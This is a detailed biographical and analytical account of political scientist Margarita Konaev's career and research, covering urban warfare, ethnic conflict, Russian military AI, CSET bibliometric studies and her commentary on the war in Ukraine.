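# Margarita Konaev's career, from the study of urban warfare and Russia to military AI

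## Education and posts, from the doctorate to the present

Margarita Konaev, who also publishes as Rita Konaev, is a political scientist who studies armed conflict. Her early research was on ethnic wars and fighting in cities, mainly in the Middle East, Russia and Eurasia. Since 2019 she has written mostly about the Russian armed forces and military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). She did most of that work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, where she rose to deputy director of analysis. CSET now lists her among its alumni.

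In 2019 Konaev's work on urban warfare came to include AI. That March she published *The Future of Urban Warfare in the Age of Megacities*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations. Konaev (2019) argued that armies need far more intelligence in a city than in open country and often fail to get it. In the first Chechen war, for instance, many junior Russian commanders advanced into Grozny without a map. The study's section on new technology covered how rebels and terrorists used social media and cheap drones against regular armies. Four months later she turned to AI in *Russian AI-Enabled Combat*, an article written with Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology at the research organization CNA. Konaev and Bendett (2019) reasoned that machines able to sort intelligence, find a way through dangerous streets and aim more precisely could reduce the toll of urban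 warfare on the side that had them. They used Russia as their case because it had sent troops into cities in Chechnya, Dagestan, Georgia, Ukraine and Syria since the mid-1990s.

The field also focused on China and paid little attention to Russia. Konaev and Bendett opened with a joke about being the neglected sibling, and went on to say that "overlooking Russia is a mistake." Konaev already knew how Russia fought in cities, so she had something to add.

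### Degrees and fellowships

Konaev earned a BA at Brandeis University and an MA in conflict resolution at Georgetown. Her published biographies give no years for either degree. She then earned a doctorate in political science at the University of Notre Dame. In her dissertation, *Power and Purpose* (Konaev 2016), she sought a demographic explanation for why some self-determination conflicts (violent disputes between a government and an ethnonational group that seeks autonomy or independence) resume after the fighting stops. One of her two case studies was the Russo-Chechen conflict, so she was studying Russia well before AI. Sebastian Rosato supervised the dissertation, and Tanisha Fazal, Patrick Regan and Gary Goertz sat on the committee. She defended it on 30 June 2016.

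Konaev then held a series of short research posts, a common start for a new PhD in the United States. A pre-doctoral fellowship supports a student who is still finishing a dissertation. A postdoctoral fellowship gives a new PhD a fixed term, often a year or two, to turn the dissertation into publications and look for a longer appointment.

Konaev spent the academic year 2016–17 at Perry World House, a centre for global affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. Its biography of her, *Margarita Konaev*, places her research at the intersection of international security and demography, studying how the size, distribution, composition and growth of populations affect attempts to prevent or end wars. She worked there on a book manuscript based on her dissertation and on articles about urbanization and the changing nature of warfare. Urbanization is itself a demographic shift, so her move to studying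 cities looks more like a narrowing of her field than a change of field. Her later biographies list journals and policy outlets but do not mention the book.

Perry World House calls Konaev a postdoctoral fellow, but the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point where she later held a fellowship, calls the same post pre-doctoral. Perry World House is probably right, since she had passed her defence before the academic year began. An author note elsewhere on the institute's site, for an article on urban conflict by Konaev and Spencer, lists her as a post-doctoral fellow at Perry World House and, before that, a pre-doctoral fellow at the Notre Dame International Security Center. Whoever wrote the institute's shorter biography seems to have confused the two posts.

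By 2018 she had moved to a postdoctoral fellowship at the Center for Strategic Studies in Tufts University's Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy. There she studied how population growth and urbanization affect the way wars are fought, and what this means for civilians in cities under attack. Her biographies don't give exact dates for the Fletcher post, but it overlapped with her 2018–19 fellowship at the Modern War Institute at West Point. Lawfare's author page, *Margarita Konaev*, lists the two posts together and describes the West Point one as non-resident. A non-resident fellow normally keeps a main job elsewhere and contributes articles, talks or advice under the host's name. The affiliation gave Konaev a military readership for work she had begun in political science departments. John Spencer, her co-author on the urban conflict article, was an army major and the institute's deputy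 director.

Before CSET, Konaev worked outside research on war, as a senior principal in the marketing and communications practice at Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to business executives. No biography gives dates for the job or describes her duties. The usual wording, "Before joining CSET", suggests that she held it directly before CSET. The biography in her March 2019 study is consistent with that, because it mentions West Point but no longer Fletcher. The job could still have overlapped with the non-resident fellowship.

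### What CSET is

CSET began work in 2019. Defense One's author page *Margarita Konaev* describes it as a policy research organization within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies how new technologies, currently AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, affect security, and writes mainly for American policymakers. The centre describes its analysis as nonpartisan.

CSET groups its projects into "lines of research" and assigns data staff to them, whereas a scholar in a university department typically picks a question and pursues it alone or with a colleague or two. According to a CSET job notice, *Data Research Analyst*, the analysts help research fellows draw up proposals, find and judge data sources, choose methods for drawing inferences from them and review one another's code. Another notice, *Survey Researcher*, is for someone to design questionnaires and samples, and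 lists data scientists, software engineers and a translation lead as part of the team. Translation matters because much of the evidence on foreign technology programmes is in languages that few officials in Washington read. CSET also translated its August 2023 study of South Korea's AI industry into Korean.

Konaev had already worked with data in her dissertation, which combined statistics with case studies, but at CSET she had a staff to collect it for the first time. The effect on her output shows in the publications listed with *Margarita Konaev*, the centre's biography of her. Between 2020 and 2023 she worked on studies that drew on robotics patents from 2005 to 2019, English-language papers by Russian AI researchers, a survey of AI professionals, and purchasing records of the US Department of Defense and the Chinese military from April to November 2020. Her publications also extend well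 beyond Russia and the Pentagon, to Chinese technology companies in Southeast Asia and AI cooperation among the United States, Australia, Japan and India.

### From research fellow to deputy director

The earliest firm date for Konaev at CSET is 31 July 2019, when she and Bendett published their article, which she signed as a research fellow, so she joined in the centre's first year. The note under the article listed her interests as urban warfare, military applications of AI and Russian military innovation. By January 2022, her one-line description on CSET's team page no longer mentioned urban warfare but kept the other two interests. She continued to comment on urban warfare after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February.

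She was still a research fellow in April 2021. A copy of the team page from 22 January 2022 lists her as associate director of analysis and research fellow, so she was promoted during those nine months. In a March 2022 round-up of its researchers' press appearances, CSET called her "Assistant Director of Analysis" near the top and "Associate Director" in a short profile at the end. The second title is almost certainly right, because it matches the January page and Georgetown has advertised a post under that name.

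That advertisement, Georgetown University's *Associate Director of Analysis, Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, gives a fair idea of the job, although it is undated and the duties may have changed since Konaev held the title. The associate director reports to the director of analysis, runs research projects, checks the quality of other people's projects and manages junior researchers. The post also involves briefings and quick policy memos or opinion pieces, some with the executive director. Public commentary was a visible part of Konaev's work. The March 2022 round-up lists her comments on the war in Ukraine to CNBC, NPR, Vox and *The Washington Post*, and to Politico on the investment that Russian AI research stood to lose as foreign technology companies left the country.

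She was promoted to deputy director of analysis after March 2022, but the exact date is unclear. The new title appears in CSET's *Next in AI's gold rush*, an undated notice of a *Washington Post* article in which she expected armies to use AI software in combat "in the new year." The article's discussion of chatbots suggests that it dates from the winter of 2022–23 at the earliest. She kept her research fellowship when she moved into management, and she continued to publish. Brookings's guest-author page, *Margarita Konaev*, gives both titles, research fellow in the text and deputy director beside her name.

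CSET does not seem to have published a description of the deputy's duties. The nearest guide is *Director of Analysis*, its 2025 job notice for the position above. The director reports to the executive director, sets the research agenda and oversees more than 25 researchers. The director also manages outside review of drafts and has to make sure that the methods and recommendations are sound. A deputy would presumably share this work and stand in when needed, but how the two divided it in Konaev's time is unknown.

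### Outside appointments

While at CSET, Konaev took on two affiliations with think tanks in Washington. On 7 April 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on defence and foreign policy, announced that she had joined its technology and national security programme as an adjunct senior fellow. Adjunct fellows keep a main job elsewhere. CNAS (2021) listed her subjects as military applications of AI and Russian military innovation, the same two as at CSET. Paul Scharre, then the think tank's director of studies, welcomed her expertise on technology and national security.

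The second was with the Atlantic Council, as a nonresident senior fellow in Forward Defense, a programme on American military power and deterrence. She held that post by 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, when the Atlantic Council publicized her remarks on how Russia fights in cities (*Konaev in India Today on Russian urban warfare campaigns*, 2022). Her fellowship has since ended.

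| Dates | Institution | Degree or title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Brandeis University | BA | Not given |
| Not given | Georgetown University | MA | Conflict resolution |
| Not given | Notre Dame International Security Center | Pre-doctoral fellow | Not given |
| Defended 30 June 2016 | University of Notre Dame | PhD in political science | Why self-determination conflicts recur |
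| 2016–17 | Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania | Postdoctoral fellow | Demography, urbanization and war |
| 2018; full dates not given | Fletcher School, Tufts University | Postdoctoral fellow | Urbanization and armed conflict |
| 2018–19 | Modern War Institute, West Point | Non-resident fellow | Urban warfare |
| Before CSET; not dated | Gartner | Senior principal | Marketing and communications |
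| By July 2019 | CSET | Research fellow | Military AI, Russia, urban warfare |
| By January 2022 | CSET | Associate director of analysis | Military AI, Russia |
| After March 2022 | CSET | Deputy director of analysis | Military AI, Russia |
| From April 2021 | CNAS | Adjunct senior fellow | Military AI, Russia |
| By February 2022; ended | Atlantic Council | Nonresident senior fellow | Defence policy |

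### Present position

Konaev no longer works at CSET. The centre lists her biography under "Alumni" and describes her post there in the past tense. Its current staff list, *Our Team*, does not include her or any deputy director of analysis. Cara LaPointe is now the director of analysis, and Owen Daniels, who wrote several articles with Konaev on the war in Ukraine, is the associate director.

Other organizations still place her at CSET. The Atlantic Council's biography, *Margarita Konaev*, puts its own fellowship in the past tense but still lists her as deputy director at CSET. The CNAS biography, *Margarita "Rita" Konaev*, describes her as a current CSET research fellow, which was already out of date as a full account of her role in January 2022. Neither is good evidence that she is still there, because organizations rarely update the biographies of part-time affiliates. Lawfare, for example,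 still lists her at Tufts and West Point. CSET is the better authority on who works there.

Konaev has left CSET, but she was probably still there in the second half of 2023. Her CSET publication list runs roughly from newest to oldest, and above the items of August 2023 is a *Foreign Affairs* article on Ukraine's summer counteroffensive that introduces her as "CSET's Margarita Konaev". Web searches turn up neither a leaving date nor a later employer, and CSET's biography gives no reason for the move.

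Konaev's only affiliation that still appears to be current is her adjunct senior fellowship at CNAS. CNAS lists her in that post, and CSET describes its own post in the past tense but writes in the same biography that she "is also" an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because CNAS has left other parts of her biography unchanged for years and CSET may have updated only the sentence about itself.

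## Research on ethnic conflict and war in cities

### Group size and lasting peace

In her dissertation, Konaev argued that the balance of population between the two sides explains much of why ethnic wars recur. Earlier scholars had mostly attributed renewed wars to badly designed political institutions or to divisions too deep to settle. In her account, an ethnonational group's relative size and where its members live always affect the fighting, often keep either side from winning decisively, and sometimes rule out a negotiated settlement. She expected war to recur most readily where the rebels fought for a relatively large group, especially the country's largest minority.

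She tested the idea statistically on 103 violent self-determination movements between 1946 and 2012, then traced the path to war and the search for peace in the Israeli-Palestinian and Russo-Chechen conflicts. The Palestinians, who are numerous relative to Israel's population, fit the theory well. The Chechens are harder to explain because they make up about 1% of Russia's population, far fewer than the Tatars, yet a second war broke out in 1999, three years after the first ended. Size alone can't account for that, so the theory has to rely more on its other factor, settlement, since most Chechens live together in one republic.

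If Konaev was right, mediators can do less than they might hope, because they can redraft a constitution or a power-sharing deal but cannot change a group's share of the population.

Konaev also considered group size in her work with the political scientist Kirstin Brathwaite. In *Dangerous neighborhoods*, Konaev and Brathwaite (2019) asked how ethnic conflict spreads from one country to the next. They argued that governments help to spread it by repressing an ethnic group at home, which fights back if it has the political opportunity to mobilize.

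Repression and rebellion reinforce each other, which makes them hard to study separately. Konaev and Brathwaite therefore used a bivariate probit model on data from 1976 to 2009. The model estimates the probabilities of two yes-or-no outcomes together, here an escalation of repression and the spread of conflict, and allows for unmeasured causes they share. Both outcomes were more likely where there were relatively large, territorially concentrated groups. This agrees with the dissertation, though a joint estimate does not by itself establish that the repression came first. A government may crack down because it expects a revolt.

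### Soldiers in divided cities

Brathwaite and Konaev's other article, *War in the City*, appeared online in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019 and in print in 2022. In it, they asked how a city's ethnic geography affects the combat effectiveness of soldiers sent to fight there. Combat effectiveness means soldiers' skill and will to engage the enemy in an organized way. An army can be effective in a city in this sense and still lose the war.

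Brathwaite and Konaev sorted cities into three types. In a homogeneous city, one group makes up at least 90% of the residents. Where a minority exceeds 10%, the city is segregated if the groups live in separate districts and intermixed if they live side by side. They proposed that this geography affects soldiers through intelligence and public opinion. Intelligence mostly affects skill, since soldiers need residents to tell them who the insurgents are. Public opinion mostly affects will, since it influences how much force an army can use and how long it will keep fighting.

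Belfast from 1969 to 1975, one of their two cases, is an example of a segregated city. About 28% of its people were Catholic, and Catholics and Protestants lived largely apart. When British troops arrived in August 1969, they could tell from a map where Irish republican gunmen were likely to shelter, and they could close off those streets. In July 1970 they put the Catholic Lower Falls under curfew and searched it house by house. But the gunmen's neighbours, who knew the most about them, also ran the greatest risk by informing and had less reason to help after a search like that. Protestants were friendlier to the army but knew less about what went on in Catholic streets. Opinion divided along the same lines, so a measure that reassured one community could turn the other against the troops.

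The second case was the first Intifada, the Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation that began in 1987. The towns of the West Bank and Gaza were almost entirely Palestinian, so they counted as homogeneous under the 90% rule, and Israeli soldiers had few friendly residents to rely on.

The two cases can show how a mechanism might work, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of ethnic geography. Britain was using troops among its own citizens against an underground group with guns and bombs, while Israel was holding occupied territory against a revolt made up largely of strikes, protests and stone-throwing. Brathwaite and Konaev had no full case of an intermixed city, so that part of the typology has the least support. Ethnic geography can also change during a war. In Belfast, rioting in August 1969 drove thousands of people out of mixed streets, which helped produce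 the segregation that is supposed to explain the conflict.

Baghdad would have been a good third case, because sectarian killings in 2006 and 2007 left many of its mixed districts segregated. American forces had already found there in 2003 that treating Iraqis as a single population did not work, as Konaev noted in her study for the French Institute of International Relations.

A more basic objection comes from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, whose work she also cited in that study. He argues that cities favour governments "regardless of their social characteristics" because states keep most of their power there and an army can hold a town more easily than a large and distant countryside. If so, a city's ethnic map should matter little. Konaev reported a similar finding from the research organization RAND, that urban insurgencies had traditionally been the easiest kind to defeat.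 Brazil's urban guerrillas, for instance, had been defeated by 1971.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Kalyvas studied who ends up in control, while Brathwaite and Konaev studied how well soldiers fight before control is settled. Some of the usual explanations for the weakness of urban rebels also don't apply in a segregated city. Residents of a district like the Lower Falls had the close ethnic networks and strong attachment to territory that scholars have argued villagers have and city-dwellers lack.

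*War in the City* also leaves out the rest of the country. *Urban Concentration and Civil War* cites Brathwaite and Konaev on the growing role of cities in warfare, but argues that the link between cities and high-intensity civil war depends heavily on whether a country's urban population is concentrated in a few cities or spread over many. This is compatible with the argument of *War in the City*, which concerns the districts within a city.

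### Megacities and the limits of force

Konaev's March 2019 study for the French institute was much broader and mostly left out ethnic geography. It has no new data and draws on military manuals, histories of battles, and reports by aid agencies and research organizations, so it is best read as a synthesis of what specialists then believed.

Her main claim was that cities "level the playing field" between regular armies and weaker armed groups. Streets and stairwells break a large force into small teams that cannot see or hear one another. Walls block radio and satellite navigation signals. Having civilians nearby limits how an army can use artillery and air power, at least if it respects the law. In the battle for Mosul, between 3,000 and 5,000 Islamic State fighters held out for nine months against nearly 100,000 Iraqi troops and allied militiamen, who had American-led air support.

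Under standard military doctrine, an army surrounds a city first and then works inward. Konaev doubted that any army could do this to a megacity, a city of more than 10 million people. The world had one megacity in 1950 and 31 by 2019. Few states could raise enough troops to surround a place that size, and probably none could sustain the effort politically. But she suggested that an army may need to isolate only the enemy inside the city. American forces did this in 2008 in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad, where they built a 12-foot concrete wall to cut a militia off from the market that supplied it.

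She also doubted that accurate weapons would spare civilians. If the first strike misses the fighters, they move to the next building and that is struck too, so a series of precise attacks can flatten a neighbourhood. An Associated Press investigation put civilian deaths in Mosul at 9,000 to 11,000, nearly ten times earlier estimates, and attributed at least 3,200 of them to Iraqi or coalition fire. Restraint could still help. After NATO's force in Afghanistan restricted some air-delivered weapons and improved its training from 2007, the civilian casualties attributed to it fell by almost 75% by the end of its mission in 2014.

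Konaev ended with two rules for governments. The first was that technology cannot solve every problem of fighting in a city. Armies were using machines to reduce the number of people on the battlefield, but armed groups were drawing more people in through social media, and someone still had to clear and hold the buildings. The second was that military force cannot solve a city's social problems. She was thinking of Latin America, where Brazil and Mexico had sent soldiers against drug gangs with little success. She preferred the example of Medellín, Colombia, which combined policing with spending on transport and public services in poor districts, and where homicides fell steeply.

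### Whether cities are neutral

David Betz, a professor of war studies at King's College London, and Hugo Stanford-Tuck, a British infantry officer, soon challenged the idea that cities favour the weaker side. In *The City Is Neutral* (2019), they argued that urban terrain affects everyone equally and rewards whoever has prepared for it. They saw no reason why a professional Western army should not be the side that had prepared.

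Konaev, like Betz and Stanford-Tuck, started from a 1996 prediction by Charles Krulak, a general in the US Marine Corps, that future war would be the "stepchild" of Somalia and Chechnya, where regular forces had fared badly in city streets. Konaev thought events had proved Krulak right. In *The City Is Neutral*, Betz and Stanford-Tuck agreed that urban war would become more common, but they treated his remark as a standard part of an orthodoxy that had made generals and politicians needlessly afraid of cities.

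They had done more first-hand research than she had. Between 2014 and 2017 they visited training sites and exercises in six countries and interviewed more than 40 officers, trainers and specialists. They concluded that armies had drawn too many lessons from Stalingrad, an unusual battle, and had come to rely on massive firepower and huge numbers of troops. They wanted better training first, then bolder commanders, then new technology. In their "strongest gang" model, small units act quickly and simultaneously, under a clear overall aim and with less control from above.

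The Modern War Institute published a long reply by John Spencer, who had written with Konaev in 2018. She did not co-write the reply, but Spencer defended much the same position. He argued that concrete stops bullets as well as hiding a defender, while jungle plants only hide him, and that bombing a concrete building can leave rubble that protects the defender even better. He added that civilians take sides. The laws of war restrict an attacker more in a crowded city than anywhere else, and Spencer found it alarming that Betz and Stanford-Tuck had not mentioned them. He also argued that one of their own examples, Jerusalem in 70 AD, supported his position, because untrained rebels throwing stones from rooftops repeatedly drove back Roman legions that were almost unbeatable in the open.

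One of Spencer's corrections to Betz and Stanford-Tuck also applies to Konaev. They had cited the capture of Aachen in 1944 as a victory by two American battalions over a much larger German garrison, and Konaev had written that the Americans won there despite being outnumbered three to one. Spencer counted the troops who encircled the city as well as those who cleared it, and estimated that the Americans outnumbered the Germans by three or four to one. Aachen still supports Konaev's point about isolating a city, but it does not show that isolation can make up for a lack of troops.

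Spencer has the stronger argument about terrain. If cities were neutral, the Islamic State would have done as well in open desert as it did in Mosul, which is hard to believe. But the attackers eventually won in Mosul, as they did in Aachen and Manila. The defenders made victory slower and bloodier but didn't prevent it, roughly as one would expect from Kalyvas's view. Konaev's evidence therefore doesn't support a phrase as strong as "levelling the playing field".

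### Kyiv and Mariupol

In February 2022, two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Konaev applied this research to the battle for Kyiv in The Economist's *Russia's Way of Conducting Urban Warfare Bodes Ill for Kyiv* (2022). She said that a siege works only if it blocks every way in and out, because otherwise weapons and reinforcements keep arriving. She thought Russia had learned this in the first Chechen war, when its troops left dozens of roads into Grozny unguarded, and she expected heavier air and artillery bombardment "before anything else." A day later the Atlantic Council publicized her description of the Russian way of fighting in cities as "devastation, displacement, and depopulation."

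The battle for Mariupol went much as she had described. Russian forces surrounded the city by early March and shelled it for weeks. Most of its residents fled, much of its housing was destroyed, and the last defenders surrendered in May.

Russia opened its attack on Kyiv with a helicopter assault on an airfield just outside the capital and a rush of armoured columns, without a long bombardment beforehand. Its troops never closed the roads to the south, so supplies continued to reach the city. The troops had withdrawn from the region by early April 2022. Konaev was right about what a siege requires, but she gave the Russian army too much credit for having learned it, as she had in 2019 when she listed Russia among the states with significant experience of urban combat.

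Konaev soon took a harsher view, writing in *Foreign Policy* in the first months of the war that Russia had overestimated its own capabilities and underestimated the difficulty of urban warfare, according to CSET's summary of the article.

The war in Ukraine also exposed a gap in her earlier work, most of which dealt with armies fighting insurgents. A later study in Small Wars Journal used Kyiv and Mariupol to argue that large wars between modern states are wars of attrition, won by exhausting the other side. In such wars, the result in any one city depends heavily on how many troops and shells each country can keep sending.

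### AI and the length of urban wars

In October 2019, three months after her War on the Rocks article with Bendett on Russia, Konaev considered AI in urban combat from the American side. She wrote *With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars* (Konaev, 2019) in response to a call for ideas on how AI would affect the character or nature of war. The call came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. Konaev used cities as her test case because they put so much strain on an army's technology.

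Konaev reasoned that AI would make each engagement move faster, first by speeding up the analysis of intelligence. Analysts were spending hours going through drone video, and in a city the information could be out of date within minutes, once a wall had collapsed or a street had changed hands. Software that sorted images quickly would help, and Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, had already used it against the Islamic State. AI could also combine reports from many sources into one picture for commanders, and might one day suggest courses of action.

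Konaev's more original argument is that military AI could prolong wars. She expected robotic scouts, driverless supply trucks and better-protected vehicles to save soldiers' lives. Heavy casualties tend to turn the public against a war, so leaders who lose fewer soldiers have less reason to end it. She pointed to American drone strikes, which had gone on for nearly two decades with broad public support, partly because they put no American personnel at risk. Human rights groups had already warned that autonomous weapons might make wars easier to start, but Konaev worried that some uses of AI would also make them easier to continue. She urged the Pentagon to examine the combined effect of its AI projects, since they could prolong a war even if each one met its own goals.

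Konaev's argument assumes that casualties put real pressure on leaders. She thought this held to some extent even for autocrats, and named Russia among the regimes that were becoming less willing to send their own forces into direct combat with heavy casualties. The invasion of Ukraine is strong evidence against that example, since by the count in Small Wars Journal, Russia had lost more than 70,000 soldiers killed and was still fighting. The invasion shows that a war can become very long even when technology does not keep losses down, though it does not refute her view of democracies, which was always the stronger part of her argument.

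*Obstructive warfare*, a later paper on the military risks of AI, also predicts more fighting in cities and longer wars, but for a different reason than Konaev's. It argues that AI-enabled sensors will make troops in the open easier to find and hit, so both sides will dig in or take cover among buildings. Wars would then drag on because neither side could move, even if both were suffering very heavy losses. This is closer to what happened in Ukraine than Konaev's account, in which leaders can keep fighting because so few of their own soldiers are dying.

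## Russian military AI and the war in Ukraine

### Robots in Syria

In 2019, Konaev and Bendett argued for watching Russian military AI, and their case depended heavily on Syria, where Russia was trying out new equipment. In *Russian AI-Enabled Combat* they described the Uran-6, a remote-controlled mine-clearing vehicle, and two small scouting robots, the Scarab and the Sphera. Drones had given Russian commanders their first real view of a battlefield, day and night, and helped gunners correct their aim.

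Little of this was AI. An operator steered the Uran-6, and the Leer-3 was an electronic warfare system whose drone took over mobile phone signals and could send texts, images and video to as many as 6,000 phones. Most of the AI was still to come. Engineers were developing the Nerehta, a small ground vehicle that was supposedly a test bed for military AI, and the Shturm, an unmanned vehicle built on a tank chassis for street fighting. The defence ministry had also announced an AI-enabled system to coordinate aircraft and missile batteries in Crimea.

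In May 2018 Russia revealed that it had tested the Uran-9, an armed robot the size of a small tank. A month later defence officials admitted that it had failed on its first mission in Syria and that its operator had trouble following the battle through its sensors. The military concluded that for the time being such vehicles should only attack stationary targets or help to breach defences. Konaev and Bendett suggested that a limited form of AI might solve the operator's problem. That was a reasonable guess, but the episode is better evidence of how much work Russia still had to do.

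Konaev and Bendett had firmer evidence on information operations. In at least one case in eastern Ukraine, soldiers' families received texts saying their sons had been killed, and called or texted the soldiers to check. The soldiers then got a message urging them to retreat, and artillery hit the place where Russian-backed separatists had detected the surge in phone traffic. This worked without AI, but they expected machine learning to make such operations cheaper and better targeted, for example through fake accounts whose posts no one had to write by hand or a forged video of American troops committing atrocities.

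Konaev and Bendett did not expect Russia to lead the world in AI. They also warned that a network of robots, soldiers and command posts would need secure communications, and that resupplying unmanned vehicles in combat was an unsolved problem. The article's weakness is its reliance on announcements from the Russian defence ministry, which had reason to exaggerate. Konaev and Bendett marked many of these as unconfirmed, but their conclusion that Russian advances threatened American superiority is stronger than the evidence supports.

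### The strategy of October 2019

Russia adopted a national AI strategy on 10 October 2019, and CSET published a translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). Konaev assessed the strategy later that month in *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019). She noted that it covered finance, industry, services and health care but left out defence, although the armed forces were working on robots, drones and command systems that could use AI. It therefore omitted the programmes that she and Bendett had described three months earlier.

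The strategy also gave public authorities priority access to shared data, including data from surveillance systems. Earlier that year, President Trump had issued an order that aimed to open American government data to private developers. Konaev thought this contrast was typical of how the two countries approach innovation.

She doubted that Russia would carry out the plan on time. The plan set goals for 2024 and 2030 but had only vague measures of progress, and it left unclear who led the commission in charge and whether the government had secured the money. Private investment in Russian AI was small, so the state would have to pay for most of the work while the economy was stagnant and under sanctions.

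### Counting papers

One of the goals for 2024 was to significantly increase the number of Russian AI papers in leading international journals and how often other scientists cited them. *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018* (Konaev and Dunham 2020) measured what Russia was already publishing. Analysts disagree about which research counts as AI, so Konaev and James Dunham, a CSET colleague, inferred a working definition from a large online repository of preprints instead of choosing keywords. They used it to automatically identify AI papers in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly publications, and kept all those in English with at least one author at a Russian institution. To compare topics, they assigned each paper to the one field that matched it best.

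They found 7,095 papers. Annual output had grown more than sixfold, but over the same nine years American researchers published 271,464 papers and Chinese researchers 262,112, or 38 and 37 times as many. In machine learning the American lead was 58 to 1. Nearly half of the Russian papers fell into six fields, which the main text gives as computer vision, pattern recognition, linguistics, natural language processing, robotics and machine learning. (The summary has algorithms in place of machine learning.)

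The growth partly reflects a change in incentives. Since 2013 leading Russian universities, especially those in a government programme called Project 5–100, had focused on publishing in journals that international databases index. Russian scientists may therefore have been publishing more of their work in English rather than doing six times as much research. Konaev and Dunham also searched for papers in Russian, but the database held very few.

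Military research is a bigger gap, because Russian rules forbid scientists to publish work with military applications, and many universities have staff who check papers before they go abroad. Konaev and Dunham therefore argued indirectly that advances in civilian robotics or computer vision could find military uses, since the state pays for most Russian science and wanted closer ties between universities and the armed forces. They did not claim that the papers themselves described weapons or surveillance systems.

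### Cooperation with China

Russia might have made up for its weakness by working with China, and both governments had declared 2020 and 2021 years of joint scientific innovation. In August 2021 CSET published *Headline or Trend Line?*, which Konaev wrote with Andrew Imbrie, Ryan Fedasiuk, Emily S. Weinstein, Katerina Sedova and James Dunham. They compared the official declarations with two measures of cooperation, English-language AI papers with authors from both countries and private AI investment between the two countries.

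They found 296 joint Russian-Chinese papers between 2010 and 2019, about 2% of Russia's AI output and less than 0.1% of China's. The annual number had risen fourteenfold, but from almost nothing. Americans and Chinese wrote nearly 129 times as many papers together. CSET's ratios also imply that Russians wrote with Americans about two and a half times as often as with Chinese. The total in the 2020 study would put the 2% share nearer 3 or 4%, so the two studies probably used different sets of papers.

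Investment between Russia and China came to $879 million in 12 deals from 2016 to 2019, plus five deals of undisclosed value. More than half of the money came in 2017. No one disclosed a deal in 2020, but the total for 2021 had passed $300 million by January. With so few deals, a single large one can look like a trend. Most of the money went from Russia to China, the opposite of what one would expect if China were building up Russian AI.

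Breaking Defense (2021) covered the study together with a warning from the head of US Strategic Command about Chinese-Russian coordination, although the study mainly found that the two countries did little together in AI. In *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called support from China, Iran and North Korea essential to the Russian war effort. It found that Russia easily absorbs Chinese equipment that replaces familiar tools but struggles to use Chinese help with targeting, which requires its forces to work differently. Konaev and her colleagues were right to doubt the depth of the partnership, but their study measured joint papers and private investment, and supplies have mattered more in the war in Ukraine.

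### Counting patents

Patents are closer to weapons than papers are. In *Trends in Robotics Patents* (2021), Konaev and Sara Abdulla, who was a data research analyst at CSET, used a database from the firm 1790 Analytics that covered 88 countries from 2005 to 2019.

Inventors often apply to patent the same invention in several countries, so Konaev and Abdulla counted patent families, meaning all the documents that result from one initial application. They included a family if at least one office had granted a patent, and credited it to the country where it was first filed. They left out utility models, a cheaper form of protection with a lower standard of novelty.

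Russia had about 2% of the world's robotics patents (1,701 of 72,618) but 17% of the military ones (76 of 446), which put it third behind the United States with 117 and China with 111. The 17% share is the best figure in Konaev's work to support the view that Russia deserved more attention than its size in the field suggested.

It is still only about five patents a year. Russia's patent office granted around three quarters of all applications in 2019, while the American and Chinese offices granted less than 43%, so a count of granted patents may overstate Russia's relative output. Secrecy probably has the opposite effect, since many defence firms prefer not to describe an invention in public. Only 12 of Russia's robotics patents had AI features, out of 1,116 worldwide. Russian inventors patented military vehicles and their parts much more often than software that might let a vehicle act on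 its own.

Konaev and Abdulla cautioned that patents are not the same as innovation or adoption. Counts of papers and patents can show what a country's researchers work on and whether their interest is growing, but not whether a weapon works when the enemy jams its signals, how many a factory can build or whether soldiers know how to use it. Purchasing records, which Konaev and other colleagues used to compare the American and Chinese militaries, come closer to showing these things.

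*How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a later CSIS report, provides a rough check on the publication study. According to the report, the Russian military rates its computer vision and signal analysis at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, but its natural language processing at only 1 to 3, an early experimental stage. These self-assessments may be generous. Computer vision and language were both among the top fields in Konaev and Dunham's count, so a high number of papers corresponded to high readiness in computer vision but not in language. CSIS attributed the gap to military priorities and practical obstacles. Target recognition is immediately useful in battle and has plenty of training data, whereas software for analysing documents faced a shortage of certified programs and resistance within organizations.

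### Higher and lower estimates

Other specialists disagreed about how seriously to take Russia. The Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) gave the country "no chance of catching up" with the United States and China, even if AI became its top priority, though it might lead in certain areas. Konaev and Bendett had not expected Russia to catch up either. They sounded much less bleak because they were asking how much damage a country could do with AI while remaining behind.

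A report by Chatham House (2021), a British policy institute, was closer to their view. It warned Western governments against discounting Russia's ability to use AI against their interests, and noted that Russia had tested more than 600 new weapons and other pieces of equipment in Syria. Bendett co-wrote the report, so it is not independent support. The number of items tested also doesn't measure how well they worked, as the Uran-9 had already shown.

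### Learning during the war

In February 2022, before the battle for Kyiv, Konaev overestimated the Russian army. She took a less favourable view of it in *Agile Ukraine, Lumbering Russia*, which she and Owen J. Daniels, her CSET colleague, published in Foreign Affairs in March 2023. They argued that Ukraine's most distinctive strength was its ability to adapt. Its soldiers had moved quickly from shoulder-fired missiles to HIMARS, a more sophisticated rocket launcher that they used against command centres and ammunition depots, and they kept finding new uses for commercial drones. Russia had been slow to recover from its failure at Kyiv and still relied mainly on sending more men and firing more shells.

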